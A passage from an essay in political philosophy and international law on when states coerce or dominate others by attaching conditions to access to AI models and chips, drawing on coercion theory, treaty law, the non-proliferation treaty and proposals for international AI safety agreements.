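Pettit's followers can reply that competition leaves the baker with very little power over us, and that even a sole supplier may have little power to act at will if it must follow rules its customers can enforce. A water company is usually a monopoly, but the law limits when it may disconnect a household, and a regulator hears complaints. The June order had few safeguards of this kind for the people it affected. By Christakis's account, it followed a ninety-minute ultimatum based on evidence nobody outside had seen, and Washington neither consulted its allies nor gave them notice.

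The degree of domination depends on how much the customer would lose, how easily it could go elsewhere, and how much control anyone has over the supplier's decision. A country that uses a foreign chatbot to draft press releases has little reason to worry, but a country that would fall from 107 to 90 if one official abroad decided to withdraw access has good reason to.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer object that unused power reduces our freedom only to the extent that someone is likely to use it. If the chance of a cut-off is one in a hundred each year, a loss of 17 amounts to an expected loss of only 0.17. This seems right about a supplier that would never use its position, but a supplier can profit from the power to cut someone off without doing so. In the renegotiation, the supplier took 8 a year from the recipient without ever stopping the service.

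### Notice, guarantees and local copies

The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that after the June order, some European researchers wanted huge joint investment in European AI, while others thought that Europe could not compete and should secure its access through contracts and trade policy. Most countries are too small to invest on that scale. We can compare the cheaper remedies by how each would change the renegotiation.

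| Protection | Recipient without a deal | Supplier without a deal | New price | Recipient with a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 0 | 11 | 99 |
| Enough notice to rebuild the old systems | 100 | 0 | 6 | 104 |
| A local copy that does most of the work | 104 | 0 | 4 | 106 |
| The supplier must pay the recipient 8 if it ends the service | 98 | −8 | 3 | 107 |
| The recipient can retaliate at a cost of 8 to the supplier | 90 | −8 | 7 | 103 |

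The last row is roughly the option the Korean professor had in mind. Only countries that make something the supplier needs can use it, and it assumes that they can retaliate without harming themselves.

A notice period is the simplest remedy. If rebuilding takes two years, the supplier promises two years' notice and keeps to the old terms in the meantime. This removes the bargaining power the supplier gained when the recipient reorganised. The recipient ends up at 104 rather than 107, because the supplier can still charge what a sole seller could have charged a new customer.

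Advance notice works poorly in emergencies, because a government can't leave a model running for two years if it really helps attackers break into hospitals. It could instead promise that an emergency order will lapse after, say, 30 days unless the government explains its reasons, and that hospitals and cyberdefenders in allied countries will keep access unless they pose the danger themselves. Neither promise would have stopped the US government from acting on 12 June.

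A continuity guarantee goes further than notice, because the supplier promises to keep providing the service on the agreed terms for a fixed period and to pay compensation if it doesn't. In the worked example, a payment of 8 is enough to protect the old price of 3, because a supplier that has to pay this much for ending the service gains nothing by renegotiating.

But a company can make promises only about its own decisions. Anthropic had no choice about the June order, and a customer with a five-year contract would have lost access on the same evening as everyone else. A company could still agree to pay compensation when its government cuts off access. If the chance of such an order is 2% a year, covering a payment of 8 would add only 0.16 to the price. But a single order can cut off every foreign customer at once, and the company might be unable to pay all their claims together.

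Governments would therefore have to give guarantees of their own. They could follow NFIB, where the Court let states that refused the Medicaid expansion keep their existing funding. A supplying government could promise that a country that rejects its conditions for the next model will keep the models it already uses. Lutnick's letter instead kept open the possibility of withdrawing Fable and Mythos again. A guarantee in a trade agreement would be harder to abandon than a minister's letter, but most such agreements contain an exception for national security, which is the reason a government is most likely to give for withdrawing access.

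Local copies of an AI model don't depend on anyone's promise of continued access, since nobody can recall them. They will gradually become outdated. A three-year-old model can still book appointments, but it would be much less useful against the latest cyberattacks.

The drawback of local copies is that nobody outside can correct the model. Anthropic was able to add a new filter to Fable within weeks because it ran the model itself. If it had given copies to fifty governments, each would have had to install the filter, and anyone who had stolen a copy could have left it out. Suppliers therefore have a good reason to refuse local copies of a model like Mythos, but a much weaker one for a model that fills in forms.

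A health ministry could keep a small local model for prescriptions and records and buy everything else from the cloud. Suppose this backup costs 0.5 a year and would hold the country at 104 after a cut-off. Even if the supplier never cuts off access, the backup improves the renegotiated result from 99 to 105.5. It is easiest to arrange before the country reorganises, while people still know how to do the work without the supplier.

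## Consent when the recipient is a state

The worked example treats the recipient as one party with one income, and most theories of coercion concern individuals, such as the mother with a sick child or the man on the island. A real government signs for millions of people, some of whom may be worse off under the terms it accepts, and the agreement also binds later governments.

### What carries over from people to states

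A state has no body to beat or lock up, which matters because some philosophers explain why coercion is wrong in terms of the body. In *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*, Abizadeh (2010) argues that a threat of physical force invades a person's independence because it threatens to use her body for purposes that are not her own.

Abizadeh argues that border controls coerce the foreigners they keep out. David Miller disagrees in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010), where he distinguishes coercing people from merely preventing them from doing something. In Miller's example, Jane tells Peter that she won't join him if he goes to a particular Thai restaurant, which discourages that choice but doesn't coerce him. Abizadeh replies that if Jane threatened to kill or imprison Peter for going there, she would coerce him even though every other restaurant remained open.

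Export controls, like border controls, close off one option and leave others. But their force is directed mainly at exporters and smugglers, whom the United States can fine or imprison, so Abizadeh's reply supports a chip dealer's case more than the Malaysian government's. He and Miller agree, however, that prevention also invades autonomy if it leaves too few worthwhile options. This idea does apply to states, much like Olsaretti's test of an acceptable alternative.

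International law protects officials from coercion separately from the states they represent. Under Article 51 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state's consent has no legal effect if someone obtained it by coercing the state's representative "through acts or threats directed against him" (discussed in *Coercion of a Representative of a State*). Its drafters meant this to include threats to expose a private indiscretion. So if a supplier won a contract between governments by threatening to publish a minister's conversations with its chatbot, the state's consent would have no legal effect. Article 51 would not apply if the supplier threatened the ministry's budget instead.

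A person who gives in to a threat has usually weighed a loss that she would bear herself. When a state is threatened, a minister may decide while hospital patients bear the loss, so the pressure on the minister can be much weaker than the harm to the patients. The pressure can also be stronger than the harm, for example if the supplier threatens a factory in a marginal constituency. We should therefore judge whether a state could reasonably refuse by what refusing would do to its people, not by how anxious its officials were.

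### Coercion as a constraint on freedom

Valentini, in *Coercion and (Global) Justice*, offers an account that fits states better because it requires neither a body nor a threat. She thinks coercion matters because it restricts freedom and therefore needs a justification. She distinguishes two broad forms of it:

- **Interactional coercion.** One agent foreseeably and avoidably places non-trivial constraints on another's freedom, compared with the freedom the other would have had without the intervention.
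- **Systemic coercion.** A system of rules does the same to some of the agents who live under it or are affected by it.

The agents can be groups, such as states and companies. Valentini measures from the expected baseline, so that even justified force counts as coercion.

By her definition, the November 2026 licence rule coerces data-centre companies in Malaysia and Brazil, even if security justifies it. Her definition also covers the June 2026 order that cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models, although the order required nothing of them in return.

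Valentini's account of the World Trade Organization (WTO) shows how a system can coerce even when a single offer does not. An invitation to join gives a poor country an extra option, so it isn't coercive in itself. But WTO standards have become so dominant that a country outside has almost no trade, and some countries would be freer under different rules. An offer of chips could have the same structure. Each supplier's offer might improve the recipient's position, while a network of controls run by the United States and its partners leaves a country that refuses their terms with no other supplier. Valentini holds everyone who supports a system responsible for its effects, so the Netherlands and Japan would owe a justification along with the United States.

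The main objection to this account is that it counts far too much as coercion. Valentini accepts that a chief executive who dismisses half the workforce coerces those workers, even if the company would otherwise go bankrupt. A developer that retired an old model would then coerce every ministry still using it. *Are Markets Coercive?*, a post on the blog bleedingheartlibertarian, makes a similar objection to the legal theorist Robert Hale, who thought that enforcing property rights was coercive. It argues that, by Hale's reasoning, someone who refuses to donate a kidney coerces the patient who needs it.

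The kidney case is not a problem for Valentini, because the patient is no worse off than if the other person had not been there. But this answer depends heavily on what counts as the "intervention". If it is only the dismissal, the workers are worse off because they lost their jobs, but if it is everything the employer ever did, they might never have had those jobs without it. The recipient's dispute over whether to start from 107 or 100 therefore becomes a dispute over what counts as the intervention.

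She would reply that calling something coercive means only that it needs a justification, which the developer can probably give. But this view makes the charge of coercion less useful, as Feinberg's broad account did.

Tan (2014), in *Sufficiency, Equality and the Consequences of Global Coercion*, objects that Valentini's conclusions are too modest. Valentini thinks systemic coercion calls for egalitarian principles within a state but something weaker between states, where common rules cover less of life. Tan asks why even a limited system, such as the rules of trade, should not divide its gains equally by default. In the worked example, an equal division means a price of 6, which leaves the recipient with 104, or 3 less than on the open market. A poor recipient would therefore need the exception Tan allows for departures from equality that help the less advantaged.

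### A ruler who accepts

Suppose the recipient state has a national income of 100, of which a ruling circle gets 10 and everyone else gets 90. A supplier offers a surveillance system along with ordinary AI services. In return, the ruler must give the supplier the country's health records and ban public criticism of the deal. National income rises to 103, but the ruling circle now gets 17 and everyone else gets 86. The police also use the surveillance system to find and arrest strike organisers.

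The ruler gladly accepts, and nobody has coerced or exploited him. If we look only at the state, the deal is an offer that raised its income by 3. But the citizens have lost 4, along with much of their privacy and their means of protest.

A ruler who uses an AI system to hunt down strikers clearly wrongs them, and the supplier does too if it knew he would use the system that way. A lawyer may sell a client's house if the client has authorised the sale, but a buyer who knows that the lawyer plans to keep the money can't rely on the lawyer's signature. Similarly, a ruler can waive only the claims he has authority to waive, and these don't include a striker's claim not to be hunted down. The supplier can't appeal to the nonworseness argument either, because it applies only to deals that harm no third party. On Valentini's account, the supplier may even be coercing the citizens, since it foreseeably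 and avoidably helps to restrict their freedom.

A government doesn't need every citizen's agreement to consent to a deal. Almost any trade deal harms some industry, and an elected parliament can reasonably accept that loss after a public debate. The surveillance deal is different because it also takes away the losers' means of objecting or removing the government. Elections don't solve the whole problem, since a majority has no more right than a dictator to consent to the persecution of a minority.

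If a competitor would have sold the ruler the same system, a supplier's refusal might not have helped the strikers. But that is a weak excuse for selling it, since someone who sells a weapon to a known murderer could say the same if another shop nearby sold guns.

### A government that refuses

Suppose a supplier's model has designed a treatment for a common fatal disease. The supplier will provide it only if the government changes a policy. The government refuses, and patients die without the treatment that would have saved them.

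Whether a government wrongs its patients by refusing a drug depends on what the supplier asks for in return. If the supplier asks only that hospitals store the drug safely and report side effects, a government that refuses out of pride would fail its people badly. If the supplier asks for permanent control of the country's health records, the government could be right to refuse, because it also has to protect future patients.

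If the supplier asked for a vote at the United Nations and the government refused, the supplier seems mostly to blame. By the argument from severe need, the dying patients may have a claim to the treatment, and their government can't waive that claim by refusing to trade its vote. The government might share the blame if the vote was on something trivial and agreeing would have saved thousands of lives. That would not excuse the supplier, which could have saved the same people by dropping the condition.

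If a government rejects a treatment, the supplier could still help patients directly by publishing the formula, funding an independent clinic or letting doctors use the model over the internet. Whether it may do so depends partly on how just the state is. On the view of international justice that Valentini calls statist, states that respect their citizens' freedom have a claim to non-interference, but assistance or intervention can be justified when a state is unjust. A democratic government that rejects a treatment after an open debate therefore has a much stronger claim to have its decision respected than a ruler who rejects it to punish a rebellious province.

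A foreign company doesn't gain authority over a people because their ruler lacks it. The philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni holds that liberals must take seriously the oppression of people whose governments deny their freedom and equality, but that this doesn't commit liberals to military crusades or to overriding people who disagree. A fair compromise would let a supplier bypass a government in ways that each patient can accept or decline, as long as this doesn't expose patients and doctors to reprisals. Publishing a formula usually meets this test, but secretly taking over a hospital's computers doesn't, even if the new system would save lives.

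A supplier whose own condition caused the government's refusal should drop that condition before it considers bypassing the government. If it can give patients the treatment without the government's knowledge, it can usually give it to them openly without the condition.

### Four legal tests for one demand

International lawyers have their own tests of coercion between states. Suppose a supplying government tells a country at 107 that it will license no more chips unless the country signs a treaty to match the supplier's restrictions on trade with China. Opinio Juris' *Unequal Treaties Revisited* (2026) finds a similar logic in the trade deals that President Trump announced with Malaysia and Cambodia in October 2025, which tied trade terms to alignment with American tariffs on Chinese goods.

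Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a treaty void if a state procured it "by the threat or use of force" in violation of the United Nations Charter. Institude's *From Multilateralism to Power Politics* notes that lawyers read "force" to mean only armed force. The chip treaty would therefore be valid, however much the country needed the chips.

The article is meant for cases like a treaty imposed on Iran through military pressure, which Najandimanesh (2026) discusses in *Bombs for Bargains*. The minerals agreement that Ukraine signed with the United States in 2025 is harder to classify. TRT World Research Centre's *Coercion and Consequences* asks whether an American threat to suspend military aid could count as force. A Just Security commentary asks whether a state may profit from an unlawful situation that a third state created. Russia had invaded Ukraine, so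 the United States was in a position like that of the second factory owner on Zimmerman's island. On the narrow reading, refusing to supply weapons or the AI that guides them isn't a use of force.

At the United Nations Conference on the Law of Treaties, which adopted the Convention, a group of mostly developing countries wanted Article 52 to cover economic and political pressure as well. Western governments objected that this would make too many treaties uncertain. As a compromise, the conference adopted the 1969 *Declaration on the Prohibition of Military, Political or Economic Coercion*, which condemns pressure "in any form" to coerce a state into concluding a treaty.

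The chip demand seems to be what the developing countries had in mind. But the declaration isn't binding and doesn't define coercion, so the supplier could argue that it had only made an offer. The declaration also covers only treaties, so a supplier could avoid it by asking the country to change its trade policy without signing anything.

In the early 1980s the United States cut off economic aid to Nicaragua and reduced the country's sugar quota by 90%, and in 1985 it imposed a general trade embargo. Nicaragua's lawyers admitted that some of these measures were lawful in themselves but argued that together they systematically violated the principle of non-intervention (Hofmann, Kokott and colleagues, *International Economic Law*, 1993). The International Court of Justice rejected this argument in *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), holding that a state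 need not continue trading with another for longer than it sees fit, unless a treaty or another legal obligation requires it to.

The two countries had such a treaty, a 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce, and the Court found that the embargo violated it. The Court rejected the American defence under the treaty's exception for measures "necessary" to protect essential security interests, because the United States had not shown that the embargo was necessary. Many later agreements instead allow measures that a state itself "considers necessary", which are much harder to challenge.

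A supplier with no trade agreement could therefore probably stop licensing chips without breaking the rule against intervention. It is less clear whether the supplier could lawfully threaten to stop in order to decide another country's policy towards China. The Court also held that states must not use coercion over matters that each state may decide freely, including its foreign policy. But it gave little explanation of why Nicaragua's losses fell short of coercion, so it is hard to say how much more pressure would count as coercion.

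**The EU's Anti-Coercion Regulation.** The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023) has the broadest definition of the four. The European Parliament's *Economic coercion by third countries* summarizes economic coercion as a non-EU country trying to pressure the EU or a member state into a particular choice by applying, or threatening to apply, measures that affect trade or investment. The measures do not have to be illegal. If the chip demand were made of Germany, it would fit this definition well, because refusing to license chips affects trade and the aim is to change German policy.

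Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* reports that the president threatened a 100% tariff on EU countries planning new taxes on digital services, which would also count as coercion under the Regulation. A bill in Congress is a less clear case. Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026) reports that the bill threatens restrictions that could hit the Dutch company ASML, and that the EU's trade commissioner has answered that Europe's own export controls are effective and allow "no leakage". The Regulation directs officials to consider whether the other country is acting on a legitimate, internationally recognised concern, and the US government would say that it is.

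Moral judgement and the baseline therefore still matter at a later stage. If a supplier offered Germany a new discount in return for a change of policy, it would be hard to call withholding the discount a measure against German trade.

A formal finding of coercion under the Regulation also needs a qualified majority of member states, including at least 15 of the 27. *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, by the trade policy research group GTPO, counts 27 publicly documented episodes of coercion against member states since 2016, and even the broadest directly affected only seven of them. Countries that have lost nothing must therefore agree to a finding that could lead to a trade war. GTPO wants the European Commission to make the finding and governments to keep control of the response. Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026), in *Europe needs new trade tools*, likewise think the real constraint is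 political. Malaysia and Brazil, which face the November licence rule, can't use the Regulation at all.

### Lawful demands that are still wrong

By these tests, the chip demand is probably lawful unless the supplier has a trade agreement with the recipient, but that doesn't make it fair. Article 52 determines whether a treaty is valid, and there are good reasons to keep it narrow. If economic pressure made treaties void, a country could agree to data centre inspections in order to get chips, install the chips, and then refuse the inspections, and governments could hardly rely on any agreement between a rich country and a poor one.

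The inequality that the law fails to regulate also helped shape it, since the countries that objected to a broader Article 52 included those best able to apply economic pressure. The result might have been different if the countries subject to that pressure had had as much influence.

In *The Egalitarian Objection to Coercion*, Lovett (2024) argues that coercion is objectionable because it creates asymmetries of power, and with them relationships of subordination like that of a lord and a peasant. This account doesn't depend on whether the threatened act is lawful. Lovett thinks it also helps to explain what is wrong with blackmail.

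The supplier was already more powerful before it made its demand, but the demand turns its power over chips into power over the recipient's foreign policy. If the recipient has no similar hold over the supplier, the supplier's government now helps to decide the recipient's relations with China, and the recipient's citizens can't vote that government out.

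## Conditions a state may attach

Blackmail shows that a person who is free to refuse something is not therefore free to demand whatever he likes in return for agreeing. Suppose a witness sees a driver hit a cyclist and drive away. The witness commits a crime if he asks the driver for $1,000 to keep quiet, although a shopkeeper may ask $1,000 for a bicycle that he was free to keep.

The legal scholar James Lindgren explained the difference in 1984 by asking whose leverage is being used. The driver pays the witness because he fears a lawsuit and a prosecution, but neither is the witness's to bring. The cyclist may take money to drop the lawsuit because the claim is his own, and the shopkeeper is bargaining with a bicycle he owns.

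A government that lends its own money for a data centre abroad has more freedom to set terms than one that licenses the export of Nvidia's chips. The licensing government claims the power to stop the sale because the chips could help someone attack other people, many of whom live in neither country. If it overlooks that danger in return for a vote at the United Nations, it is trading away protection that belongs partly to those people.

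Lindgren's account has gaps. A photographer who demands money to suppress an embarrassing picture is a blackmailer, even if nobody else has a claim to see it. Officials can also point out that American law lets them use export controls for foreign policy as well as national security. This is a good answer to a complaint from American voters, but those voters could not have waived a Kenyan hospital's interest in being safe from attack.

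### Three sources for the tests

In *International Trade and Labor Standards* (2006), the philosopher Christian Barry and the economist Sanjay Reddy addressed a similar problem in trade policy. They defended "rights linkage", under which a country's rights to trade would depend on whether it promotes basic labour standards, such as the abolition of forced labour. Critics had called linkage useless, unfair to poor countries and imperialistic. Barry and Reddy accepted that many versions deserved these criticisms, and asked what a version would need to avoid them.

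According to Fuller's review of their 2008 book, members should negotiate the system fairly, and nobody should impose it on them. It should follow transparent rules, share the burdens adequately, take account of different views within each country, and allow for local circumstances. Every member would have to outlaw slavery and child prostitution, but beyond that minimum each could choose standards that suited its stage of development. Rich countries would pay part of the cost. A tribunal could recommend withdrawing a country's trade preferences, but only as a last resort.

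The political theorist Ruth Grant argues in *Strings Attached* (2012) that incentives are a form of power as well as trade, so an incentive is not necessarily legitimate just because both sides gain. She asks whether it serves a legitimate purpose, whether people can respond to it voluntarily, and how it affects the character of those involved.

One of her cases is the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial crises. Any lender may want conditions that make repayment more likely. But the Fund's conditions grew to cover much of a borrower's economic policy, and a government that is running out of foreign currency can hardly refuse. In South Korea's 1997 crisis, a rescue of about $57 billion required the country to open further to imports and foreign ownership and to make it easier to lay off workers. The economist Martin Feldstein suggested asking whether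 the Fund would force the same changes on a major European economy. In 2002 the Fund revised its guidelines to attach fewer conditions and give borrowers more "ownership" of their programmes, partly because governments tend to carry out reforms badly if they never wanted them.

American courts have developed a doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, under which a government may not make people give up a constitutional right in return for a benefit, even if it could refuse them the benefit altogether. California did not have to give veterans a tax exemption, but in *Speiser v. Randall* (1958) the Supreme Court stopped it from denying the exemption to veterans who would not sign a declaration that they did not advocate overthrowing the government.

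Two cases about building permits are closer to export licences. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a couple wanted to replace their beach bungalow with a larger house. The Commission would agree only if they let the public walk across their beach, because the house would block the view of the sea from the road. The Court assumed that the Commission could have refused the permit to protect the view, or required a viewing spot. But a path along the beach would not restore the view from the road. The Court said that a condition unrelated to the reason for refusing a permit was "an out-and-out plan of extortion". In *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994), it added that the burden a condition places on the owner must be roughly proportional to the harm the building would cause.

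The doctrine gives foreigners very little protection. In 2013 the Court held that Congress could not require American health charities to adopt a policy against prostitution in return for HIV funding. In 2020 it held that Congress could require this of the charities' foreign affiliates, because foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. A foreign ministry therefore can't sue under the doctrine, though it can use the reasoning in these cases.

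We can draw six tests from this work:

1. Relatedness: the condition addresses a risk or purpose that belongs to the good being shared.
2. Proportionality: the burden is no greater than the risk warrants, and no milder condition would work nearly as well.
3. Equal application: the supplier accepts the same rule wherever it creates the same risk.
4. Basic rights: nobody has to violate anyone's basic rights in order to comply.
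5. Known rules: recipients help to write the rules, and can find out in advance what they must do.
6. A way out: a recipient can leave on terms it knew when it joined, and the supplier can't change them at will. (A continuity guarantee is one way to provide this.)

A condition can fail one of these tests and still be justified. In 2001 the United States rejected inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, partly to protect its companies' secrets, but its refusal was not a good reason to rule out inspecting suspicious laboratories in other countries.

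### Bargaining across issues

Diplomats may find the relatedness test strange, because they trade unrelated things all the time. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a country rises by 59% when it takes a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended using chips as leverage for "smart deals with geopolitical swing states". If states can negotiate over aid, trade and military bases, it is not obvious why chips should be different.

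Such bargains can help both sides. In the worked example, a sole supplier that splits the gains equally charges 6 and leaves the recipient with 104. Suppose the recipient's vote is worth 3 to the supplier, and casting it leaves the recipient 1 worse off. Including the vote adds 2 to the joint gain, so each side ends up 1 better off. The price falls to 4, and the recipient has 105 after subtracting its loss from the vote. A government with little cash and no strong views on the resolution might be glad to trade its vote for a lower price, and a ban on unrelated conditions would make it poorer.

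Linking issues can also make agreements easier to enforce. As Fuller reports, Barry and Reddy argue that a country can use power it doesn't need in one area to secure compliance in another. If country A depends on country B for chips and B depends on A for minerals, neither can safely cheat on an agreement that covers both goods.

Some conditions are admirable even though they are unrelated to the goods on offer. In 1974 the United States made normal trade with the Soviet Union depend on whether Soviet citizens could emigrate. Few people would object that emigration has nothing to do with trade, because the United States was asking the Soviet government to do what it already owed its own people. A supplier that offered a government chips in return for freeing imprisoned journalists could make the same defence.

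These are good reasons not to require relatedness in every bargain. But the calculation about the vote assumes that each side is trading something of its own. If the supplier already owes the recipient a basic service, it gives up nothing in exchange for the vote. If it waives a security control, people outside the deal bear the risk and nobody compensates them. It also matters whether the recipient can refuse the deal, because a country that can't is in no position to judge whether its vote is worth 1.

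Relatedness therefore matters most when the supplier justifies its power to refuse by citing a danger. If an export ministry blocks sales on security grounds, its conditions for lifting the block should also concern security. A development bank spending its own money has more freedom and can reasonably favor friendly states.

### Giving up the bomb

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is the usual precedent for a safety condition on a whole technology. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they were not diverting nuclear material to weapons. In return, all parties promised to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Five states that had already tested weapons could keep them for the time being.

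Members still argue over whether the suppliers kept the promise about peaceful technology. IAEA programmes help members use nuclear techniques in medicine, farming and power generation, but O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024), which proposes a similar pact for AI, grants that some in the Global South understandably feel these programmes have fallen short. Many developing countries also resent suppliers' export controls. Their complaint grew stronger in 2008, when the main nuclear suppliers opened civilian trade to India, which had never signed the treaty and had tested several bombs. Suppliers can answer that they became strict because India made the plutonium for its first test in a reactor Canada had provided for peaceful research.

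The dispute over disarmament is more bitter. The nuclear powers can point out that the number of warheads in the world has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 now, and that the treaty sets no deadline. Their critics reply that the reductions came mostly from the end of the Cold War and that all five states are modernising their arsenals. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that the duty is to conclude negotiations as well as hold them. Russia stopped taking part in its last arms control treaty with the United States in 2023 (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but none of the nuclear powers has joined it.

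The treaty easily passes the relatedness test but openly fails the test of equal application. Its enforcement is also unequal. The IAEA can inspect and report, but only the Security Council can impose sanctions, and each of the five permitted nuclear powers can veto them. Wasil and colleagues add that 13 of the 35 seats on the IAEA's board go to countries with advanced nuclear technology.

A member can leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea built up its nuclear programme for years as a member, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The remaining members have had less leverage since 1995, when they extended the treaty indefinitely and gave up the chance to withhold renewal until the nuclear powers disarmed.

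Complying has not always protected a country either. After inspectors found that Iran had broken its obligations, it agreed in 2015 to strict limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions, although the IAEA was still verifying that Iran complied. Iran then began to exceed the limits. American officials had serious objections to the deal, but any country asked to give up an AI programme in return for American benefits will remember that Iran lost its sanctions relief while it was complying.

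Non-nuclear states did get something. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. A country that gives up nuclear weapons gains a good deal if its neighbours do the same, even if the promised reactors never arrive. Whether an AI treaty could offer a similar benefit depends on how dangerous it is for many countries to have the most advanced systems.

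Chips also differ from highly enriched uranium in a way that matters for proportionality. O'Keefe calls the analogy imperfect because AI has far more harmless uses. Losing access to AI chips may soon prevent a country from running its hospitals and schools normally, whereas lacking enriched uranium does not.

### Three proposals for AI

O'Keefe, who used to work at OpenAI, proposes that the United States and its democratic allies form the core of a pact open to most states. It would work as follows:

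1. Members make developers of the most advanced models in their territory meet common safety standards, aimed only at catastrophic risks. They monitor the largest users of compute to enforce this.
2. Members that gain most from AI share the benefits, for example through subsidised models, computing capacity or cash.
3. Members use export controls and security rules to stop outsiders from acquiring dangerous systems.
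4. International experts and other members check compliance. A state that breaks the rules risks expulsion, which would cut it off from frontier hardware and software.

He says that recipients should be "in the driver's seat" when members decide what to share, and that the pact could restrain powerful members from acting alone. This arrangement is much closer to what Barry and Reddy had in mind than a letter from one supplier. He also wants benefits that a state can't keep if it breaks the agreement.

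O'Keefe argues that shared benefits compensate members for the cost of regulation. Whether they do depends on the baseline. Suppose a country has 107 before the pact, compliance costs it 2, and its share of the benefits is worth *b*. As a member, it has 105 + *b*. If it stays out and is cut off from AI completely, it has 100. It will therefore sign even if *b* is zero, which leaves it 2 worse off than before the pact. Only a *b* of at least 2 compensates it for complying.

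If the pact withholds only the most dangerous systems, outsiders can still use an open-weight model and have 105, so a country will join only if *b* is greater than zero. The less the pact withholds, the more its members must offer to persuade others to join. That is a practical reason, as well as a moral one, not to threaten to withhold ordinary AI.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that puts less emphasis on trade. Any project that will use more than a set amount of computation must accept audits of the model and of its developer's information security and risk management. An international network of government AI safety institutes oversees the audits. The treaty is conditional in that development may continue unless the institutes find the risks unacceptable, in which case they can order a pause.

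This does well on equal application, because the countries that train the largest models would bear most of the burden. Proportionality depends on the threshold. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. An Nvidia H200 chip running at 40% of its peak speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so one chip would reach 10²¹ in a month, and reaching 10²⁵ in the same time would take 10,000 chips. The lower threshold could therefore apply to a university with a single chip, while the higher one would apply only to large companies and governments.

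The known-rules test is harder to meet. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to make evaluations of AI models fully reliable, so an order to pause would rest partly on judgement. Institutes may also be able to run the most sensitive tests only on their own country's models. A state without an institute would have to trust the American or British one, unless it shared a regional institute with other states, as some researchers suggest.

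The third proposal, strategic benefit sharing, starts from the supplier's interests. Its advocates want the United States to offer AI benefits in exchange for commitments that make everyone safer. The United States would first decide what it needs, such as a promise to join a safety coalition or to stop a dangerous project. It would then choose a benefit that the other country values, such as money, monitored use of a slightly older model, or better defences against biological weapons. The two countries could carry out the bargain in small steps that either could reverse if the other cheated.

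One aim of such conditions is to keep the United States far enough ahead that it can slow down and work on safety without losing its lead. The conditions serve that purpose only if it does slow down. A country that gives up its own programme for this reason is therefore entitled to ask for some proof of American caution, such as outside audits of American developers.

Advocates distinguish sharing benefits from sharing power. A country asked to abandon its frontier programme may want a say in how the leading state uses its models, because that state could withdraw the benefits later, after the country's engineers have left. Countries might also start dangerous projects to be paid to stop them. The leading state could reduce this risk by rewarding countries that never started, though it would then be paying many governments for doing nothing.

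### Security, end use and inspections

The next table applies four of the tests to six conditions. It leaves out the tests for known rules and a way out, because their results depend more on how a supplier writes a condition than on what the condition requires.

| Condition | Related? | Proportionate? | Does the supplier accept it too? | Danger to basic rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security against theft | Yes | Usually | It easily could | Low |
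| End-use limits | Yes, for dangerous uses | If the limits are narrow | Sometimes | Low |
| Inspections | Yes | If inspectors see only what they need | Rarely | Exposure of private data |
| Forgoing frontier development | Yes, if the danger is real | Depends on the recipient's prospects | Almost never | Low |
| Excluding Chinese technology | Inside the shared system | Much less so outside it | Only partly | Low |
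| Unrelated political support | No | Sometimes | There is no common rule to apply | Depends on the demand |

Security against theft is the easiest condition to defend, because a recipient that lets someone steal a dangerous model endangers everybody, including itself. In November 2026 the United States agreed to license up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar by the end of 2028. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the deal sets requirements for physical security, remote access and knowing one's customers. (SI, short for Super Intelligence, is the administration's new name for AI.) Qatar would probably want most of these safeguards anyway.

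The deal reserves 200,000 of the chips for data centres that American companies operate. This may make the chips easier to protect, but it gives those companies control of two-thirds of the computing power. Security alone might not justify so large a share if a Qatari operator could meet the same standard.

End-use limits need more care, because a supplier can seldom see what a chip is doing and has to rely on indirect evidence. The November 2026 chip rule is based on who the data centre's large customers are and where their parent companies are headquartered. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts systems that recommend products or posts, on the ground that they don't pose the same threat. That exemption is proportionate, but headquarters are a crude guide to danger. A Chinese company designing medicines would need a licence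 for its data centre's chips, while a reckless developer from elsewhere might not.

The import restrictions that Washington has threatened against countries that tolerate evasion should also pass the tests. A tariff on Malaysian furniture would mostly hurt people who have nothing to do with the chip trade, whereas closer checks on chip shipments would affect the trade that caused the problem. The rule also lets the Commerce Secretary add countries to the list that need licences, and a government can't be sure what would keep it off that list.

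Inspections are related to the risk, but suppliers tend to want other states inspected rather than themselves. The nuclear powers voluntarily let the IAEA inspect some of their civilian facilities, and the United States could similarly open some of its data centres to foreign inspectors. Its officials would worry about trade secrets, as they did over inspections for biological weapons. Recipients worry about confidentiality too, often with better reason, since their data centres may hold medical records. O'Keefe hopes that devices built into chips could verify how people use the chips while keeping most of the data secret, but nobody knows yet how well the devices would withstand a determined government.

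### Staying away from the frontier

A country with no prospect of training a leading model loses nothing by promising not to develop frontier AI. For a country with a one-in-ten chance of building an industry worth 30, the same promise has an expected cost of 3, which would reduce its income from 107 to 104. If a supplier offers both countries the same compensation, the second therefore gains 3 less than the first.
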